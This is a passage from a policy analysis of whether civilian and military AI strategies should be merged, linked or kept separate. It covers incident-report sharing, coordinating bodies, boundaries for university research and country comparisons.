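| Defence officials help to draft civilian AI rules | Civilian rules affect armies in ways nobody considered | None | A few officials who understand both regulation and military purchasing | Rarely |
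| Shared definitions and incident reports | A hospital and an army find the same fault separately | None for voluntary sharing; a statute to compel companies | A small office to compare reports | For staff who write unclassified versions of secret reports |
| One coordinating body | Agencies undermine each other's work | A government order, or a statute if it must overrule agencies with powers of their own | A permanent secretariat from both sides | For some civilian members |

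UNIDIR offers the fullest advice on writing a defence strategy. Its draft guidelines cover the process, from early consultation to review, and twelve areas of content, including data, procurement, human resources and emergencies. They also include sections on coordinating bodies, incident recording and what defence ministries can learn from civilian AI governance.

UNIDIR warns that all this takes considerable time and resources, and advises governments to start with an imperfect strategy and revise it. This is sensible advice for a small defence ministry, which might otherwise spend two years on a complete document. A ministry with three people working on AI would do better to settle first who tests a model and who is told about its faults. A defence strategy can assign these roles without any change to the national strategy, as long as it also names the civilian agencies involved.

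Defence officials could join civilian rule-making almost immediately, since the drafts are seldom secret. The danger is that they would mainly ask for wider exemptions, which European governments showed some support for in the AI Act. Publishing the defence ministry's comments, apart from classified passages, would let legislators and campaigners see what it had asked for.

Incident reports are probably the most useful of the four for safety. Suppose the army headquarters discovers that its Mistral model invents unit positions when a field report is short. The original incident report is secret, but an officer could write in an unclassified one that this version of the model adds details when the source text has fewer than 50 words. A hospital could test for the same fault that day. The American nuclear agency did something similar when it gave Anthropic a list of warning signs without the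 weapons knowledge behind it.

For sharing incident reports to work, both institutions must define an incident the same way and record exactly which version of the model they use. If an army does not want to reveal the version, the office that compares the reports has to keep it confidential. Companies might also hesitate to contribute if their rivals could read about their faults. Voluntary sharing between public agencies avoids most of these difficulties and is a reasonable place to start.

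In a related proposal, Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggest that a voluntary group of states agree on and keep revising common standards for testing weapons that use AI. Each government would still run its own tests with its own staff, so it wouldn't have to disclose details of its weapons. Civilian testers could use some of the resulting methods, such as checks on how a model performs in unfamiliar conditions.

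Eom recommends a single coordinating body for Canada. Such a body is harder to judge because its value depends so much on its powers. The Pentagon's AI council stopped meeting for months, and the Commerce Department issued its June 2026 order against Anthropic without an interagency review. A new committee would have made little difference in either case unless agencies had to use it. A deadline and the power to suspend a decision would help more than a broad mandate.

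### The case for keeping them apart

The strongest reason to keep civilian and military AI policy partly separate is to protect open research from military secrecy. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point to China's policy of military-civil fusion and to an American proposal for military AI centres inside universities. They argue that in both cases security officials could come to influence what a department publishes and whom it hires.

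Their 2025 paper proposes that universities and companies set their own boundaries and publish their own rules, because no single policy would suit them all. They would disclose military funding and affiliations, and keep civilian and military staff, models, computers and money separate. Students and junior researchers would take part in classified work only if they explicitly chose to. An institution could also set up a board to review a project's military implications, much as existing boards review biosafety and experiments on people.

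The proposal would work better for people and money than for models, since any army can use published weights. Voluntary rules are also easy to abandon. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons and dropped the promise in February 2025. Research funders could make the boundaries last longer by writing them into grant conditions.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues still want civilian expertise to inform military policy. They argue that AI researchers have had too little say in military rules and should help write testing standards. A government could therefore adopt the boundaries the paper proposes for laboratories while its civilian and military testers exchanged results.

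Security agencies might also dominate any joint arrangement. They usually have more money, and civilian officials can't easily dispute a claim if they lack the clearance to read the evidence. The NSA's leading role in the American review of frontier models somewhat supports this worry. But formal separation doesn't guarantee protection either, since the export order against Anthropic came from the Commerce Department, a civilian body. A civilian chair, clearances for civilian members and a duty to publish decisions would give a joint body some protection.

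Keeping civilian and military AI policy apart may also preserve international agreement, since the UN adopted its main resolution on civilian AI without a vote, while several powers opposed its resolutions on military AI. This argument applies to negotiations between governments and has little bearing on how a government should organise its own ministries. South Korea, for example, includes defence in its national AI plan and also helped found the separate summits on military AI.

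### Three arrangements compared

No researcher appears to have compared how these arrangements affect safety, so the evidence comes from a few countries that differ in many other ways.

| Arrangement | Closest examples | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One merged strategy | United States, South Korea | Gives the armed forces tasks in the same plan as everyone else | American oversight posts stayed empty, and agencies still acted against each other |
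| Two strategies that refer to each other | Britain in 2021 and 2022, France in 2018 and 2019 | Each ministry writes about what it knows, and readers can find both plans | The British link weakened once newer plans replaced the old ones |
| Full separation | Canada comes fairly close | Protects open research and gives foreign governments less reason for suspicion | Nobody has a duty to pass on a fault |

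Merging the civilian and military strategies makes most sense where the same few officials would write both anyway, as in a small country, or where a president or prime minister is prepared to settle disputes between ministries. China's experience offers some evidence that merging helps find military suppliers, but not that it helps catch faults. The American record on catching faults is discouraging.

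The case for full separation is strongest for university research, where the harms of military secrecy are easy to foresee and already partly visible. Separation is a poor arrangement for testing, because an army and a hospital that use the same model both benefit from knowing how it fails, and keeping their testers apart does not protect anyone's freedom to publish.

Separate civilian and military AI strategies that refer to each other seem best for most governments, though this view rests more on reasoning than on results. The defence ministry can plan in detail, and classify what it must, without giving the civilian strategy military aims. Britain's experience suggests that cross-references alone are not enough. Both strategies should name the offices that exchange test results and incident reports, and a change to either should trigger a review of the other.

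A government could cheaply test how quickly civilian warnings about AI faults reach its armed forces. The civilian testing institute would report a real but minor fault in a model that the armed forces also use, and officials would record how many days the report took to reach the engineers running the military copy. Britain already has the testers and military officials needed for this exercise.
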